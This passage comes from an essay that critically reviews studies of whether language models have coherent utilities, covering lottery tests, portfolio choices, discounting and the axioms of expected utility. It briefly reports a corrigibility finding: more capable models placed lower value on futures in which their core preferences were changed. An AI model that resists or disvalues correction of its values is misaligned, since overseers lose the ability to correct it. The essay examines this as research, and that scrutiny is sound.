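Across the 23 models, the misfit between this function and a model's utilities correlates with MMLU score at −0.556 for realistic odds (95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.19) and 0.134 for unrealistic ones (−0.29 to 0.52). These intervals assume the models are independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives promotion a utility of 1 and burnout a utility of −1, and that the unrealistic version swaps the odds of the two starting states. The table gives the average misfit to expect from each version after choosing P and B by least squares.

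| How the model values the starting states | Realistic odds | Unrealistic odds |
|---|---|---|
| By the realistic odds, in both versions | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both at 0, midway between the endings | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| By whichever odds the version uses | 0 | 0 |

According to a caption in the paper, the losses are "much higher" with unrealistic odds. This is doubtful for the whole range of models, because the charts' axes run from 0.1 to 0.6 for realistic odds and from 0.15 to 0.50 for unrealistic ones. The largest losses therefore seem to be at least as high with realistic odds. The gap is more plausible among capable models, since a weak model that doesn't distinguish Bob's two starting states would have the same loss in both versions, as in the second row.

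The unrealistic version is still a valuable control because it helps rule out noise. If the misfit fell only because capable models give steadier answers, it should also fall with unrealistic odds, and there is no sign that it does. As models learn that hard work tends to lead to promotion, their misfit with unrealistic odds should rise, from 0.30 to 0.60 in the example. The trend is roughly flat instead, which could be because noise falls at the same time.

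The paper doesn't say whether the prompts stated the unrealistic odds, so we can't conclude that models follow familiar causal patterns more than stated probabilities. If the prompts did state the odds, capable models disregarded them in favour of what usually happens, which would count against the claim that models weight outcomes by probability. If the prompts only described Bob as working hard or not, as the labels in the published diagram do, the models had no stated odds to follow, and the researchers would have compared the same utilities with the wrong value function.

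Stating the odds in the prompt would settle this. One option could describe Bob working hard at a company that promotes 20% of its hard workers and 70% of everyone else, and the other could describe him taking it easy there. A model whose preferences depend only on the endings should prefer the second option if it weights them by the stated odds, while a model that relies on familiar patterns should prefer the first. Lotteries between kayaks and horses don't create this conflict, since nobody has expectations about the odds of getting one rather than the other.

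### Do models name their favourite option?

Mazeika and colleagues used open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, to test whether utilities guide a model's answers outside the A-or-B format. Models with higher MMLU scores named their highest-utility option more often (a correlation of 87.3%), and the largest models did so on more than 60% of the questions.

The result is good evidence that the utilities reflect more than a tendency to pick particular letters. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of options per question, which the paper doesn't give. A model that chose at random would succeed 50% of the time with two options and 10% of the time with ten.

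A model could follow its utilities in every choice and still have a rate of 60%. Suppose three paintings have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under the Thurstonian model, the best painting beats the second 76% of the time and the third 92% of the time, so it beats both between 70% and 76% of the time. With more paintings of similar value, the rate could easily fall to 60%. It would be more informative to compare the observed rate with the rate that the fitted utilities predict than with 100%.

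Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before retraining and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after they have changed. If the free-form answers had changed with the utilities, that would be the paper's best evidence that the utilities drive the answers. But training on an assembly's votes may not have changed the model's preferences among paintings, and the rate would then have stayed about the same anyway. Comparing only the questions where the favourite changed would show whether the answers changed to match.

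Another of their experiments fits less well with the idea that models are maximizers. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. More capable models discounted the future more hyperbolically, as people tend to. A hyperbolic discounter's choices can reverse as time passes. For example, if a delay of t months divides the value of money by 1 + 0.1t, $1,000 now is worth more than $1,090 next month, which is worth only $991. If both payments are moved back a year, the $1,090 is worth more, at $474 to $455. An agent like this would plan to wait for the larger sum and then, when the time came, take the smaller one. It could still average utilities perfectly at any one moment, so an agent with a low expected-utility error can still make plans that it will later abandon.

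### Newer models choosing between portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests consistency on mostly newer models, with a design that needs no list of outcomes. Twelve models without reasoning chose between investment portfolios that the prompt described only by expected return and standard deviation. The returns ran from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For open-weight models, the researchers read the internal scores for "A" and "B" directly and fitted

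V = μ − βR

where μ is the expected return, R is the average squared return, and β measures risk aversion. This V is the expected value of x − βx², with x the return, so a model that follows the formula maximizes an expected utility.

The formula explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the score gaps of the seven open-weight models. All twelve models are risk-averse, but to different degrees. Qwen 3 14B has a β of 0.003, and Ministral 3 8B has a β of 0.011. Qwen should therefore prefer a portfolio with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 40% to one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral should have the opposite preference.

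Basic consistency is also high. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk whenever there was one, and the share of consistent triples ranged from 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 100% for several others, including GPT-4o. Mazeika's team likewise found a low rate of preference cycles in GPT-4o.

These results support little more than the idea that a utility function can predict a model's risky choices. The prompts contain no probabilities and no sure outcomes, so a model could do equally well by trading one number off against another, without considering what might happen to the money. The study also doesn't test the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom. It uses "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean that adding a clearly worse third portfolio to the menu shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

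All the models do worst on this menu condition or on treating two identical portfolios alike. On the menu condition, the larger model scores lower in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o families, while the two Claude models score about the same. This pattern seems to contradict the trend towards coherence. However, the score depends on how much the log odds change, and a more decisive model has larger log odds to begin with. The change can be worked out from the published score I, which equals 2/(1 + e^D) for a change of size D. Dividing D by the model's sensitivity to return then expresses it in percentage points of expected return:

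| Model | Published score | Change in log odds | Equivalent in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 points |

These conversions are rough because they start from average scores. Still, after conversion the larger Llama is more stable than the smaller one, the Qwen models are about equal, and only GPT-4o remains clearly worse than its smaller version. So the study doesn't show that coherence declines with size, but it doesn't support a steady improvement either. If irrelevant options swayed a financial adviser as much as two to four points of return would, that would be a serious flaw.

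### Axioms in models that reason

Tak and colleagues' experiments are closer to the lottery test because their prompts state probabilities. To test continuity, they offered models $20 for certain or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A consistent model should switch from the sure sum to the gamble only once. To test independence, they checked whether a model kept its preference between two options when both were mixed with the same third option. For example, $30 and $20 became a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

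Models that reason complied more than models that don't, across families and sizes. This supports part of the trend if reasoning counts as a form of capability. It also matches Ajayi and colleagues' finding that reasoning can matter more than size.

But the tests are easier than their names suggest. The prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximize monetary gain, so a model could pass by following the instruction and doing the arithmetic. The independence example doesn't even require arithmetic, because one gamble has the same odds as the other and a better prize. Choices like those in the Allais paradox, where an agent must give up some certainty for a larger prize, would be a harder test.

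Their separate experiments on risk are more persuasive, because those prompts set no goal. They gave Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, a choice between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of a prize. The gamble's average payout was within 15% of the sure sum. From such choices they estimated how the model weights probabilities and how its utility rises with money, and found that both relationships were close to linear. This is direct evidence about how the model weights probabilities, which the published expected-utility error can't provide, but it covers only one small model and only money.

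The same model was much less consistent in other tests. It priced an object lower when selling than when buying, the reverse of the usual human pattern. An agent that acted on both prices would lose money every time it bought something and sold it again. Emotional prompts also drastically changed the model's attitude to risk. It almost never gambled when told to act afraid, and it gambled even at unfavourable odds when told to act angry. One utility function can describe its choices about money under a neutral prompt, but if the prompt changes by a sentence, a different function may fit, or none may.

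### Do the answers predict conduct?

Critics of *Utility Engineering* doubted that hypothetical choices reflect real ones. There is extra reason for this doubt with language models, because their developers train them to give certain answers to questions about values, and that training may not shape their behaviour on a long task.

Mazeika and colleagues replied that the answers are coherent, but coherent answers don't show that a model acts on them. Their open-ended experiment is a better reply, and they conclude from it that a model's values are correlated with its behaviour "in unconstrained scenarios". But a model that picks a painting to save from an imaginary fire is still only saying what it would do, so the experiment shows that two ways of asking a model what it would choose tend to agree.

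Even that agreement has limits. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny valuing people from one country above people from another when asked outright, while its A-or-B choices imply that it does. They take the choices as more revealing, which may be right, because it is easier to train a denial than to control a pattern across thousands of comparisons. But both are stated preferences, so when they conflict, we can only tell which is the better guide by observing what the model does.

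The researchers are cautious about this step in their experiment on corrigibility. More capable models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped, relative to futures in which weak ones had (the correlation between corrigibility and MMLU was −64.0%). Yet they write that this result doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values. The same caution should apply to lotteries, because a low expected-utility error doesn't indicate that a model takes risks in its work according to its utilities for the possible results.

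*AI Revealed Preferences* comes closer to testing conduct, because each model had to carry out the task it chose, so the choice affected the next few thousand words it wrote.

### Has the model just learned how averages work?

A small error may show only that capable models have learned to give sensible answers. Their training data contain many textbook problems in which the right price for a 50% chance of $100 is about $50. A model that has learned from these problems can value gambles properly when asked, just as it can convert miles to kilometres, without having any preference for money or anything else.

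Tak and colleagues, for example, asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. Its chain of thought included the point that an AI can't receive money, speculation about whether the user was testing it, and back-and-forth about which answer the user expected. The reasoning ended on "Indifferent", but the model then answered "B", for the $30. Such text is weak evidence of how a model chooses, but hardly any of this reasoning is about wanting money, even though a money-maximizer would give the same answer.

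The deflationary explanation is strong for lotteries over money but less convincing for a lottery between a kayak and a horse. No textbook gives the right value for that lottery, and in the main experiments the model had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't write out a calculation. To achieve a low error on such lotteries as the odds vary, the model would have to combine the odds with some evaluation of kayaks and horses, and place each lottery correctly among hundreds of other outcomes.

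A subtler version of the explanation is still possible, in which the model can apply any scale of value that the prompt calls for and its default answers are just one case. Mazeika and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B can take on other people's preferences when the prompt begins with a line such as "You are Joe Biden." The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it produced as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those it produced as Donald Trump. Researchers could run the lottery test on these simulated politicians too. If the error were as small for them as for the model's default answers, a small error would reflect a general skill at reasoning from a set of values, and it wouldn't show that any particular set was the model's own.

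Developers can also create a coherent attitude to risk with a little training. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, with β at 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios the model had not seen, the researchers measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, and the formula explained over 99% of the variation each time. The near risk-neutral version also did better on the menu condition than the original model. A model's choices can therefore follow an expected utility function almost perfectly because someone trained it on a few columns of numbers, so such a fit is weak evidence of how deep the preference goes.

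However, the deflationary explanation offers only limited reassurance to someone worried about what AI systems will do. A model that applies a scale of values it merely learned from text would make the same decisions as one that holds those values in some deeper sense, as long as it used that scale when it acted. The lottery test leaves open whether it does, because the test doesn't measure actions.
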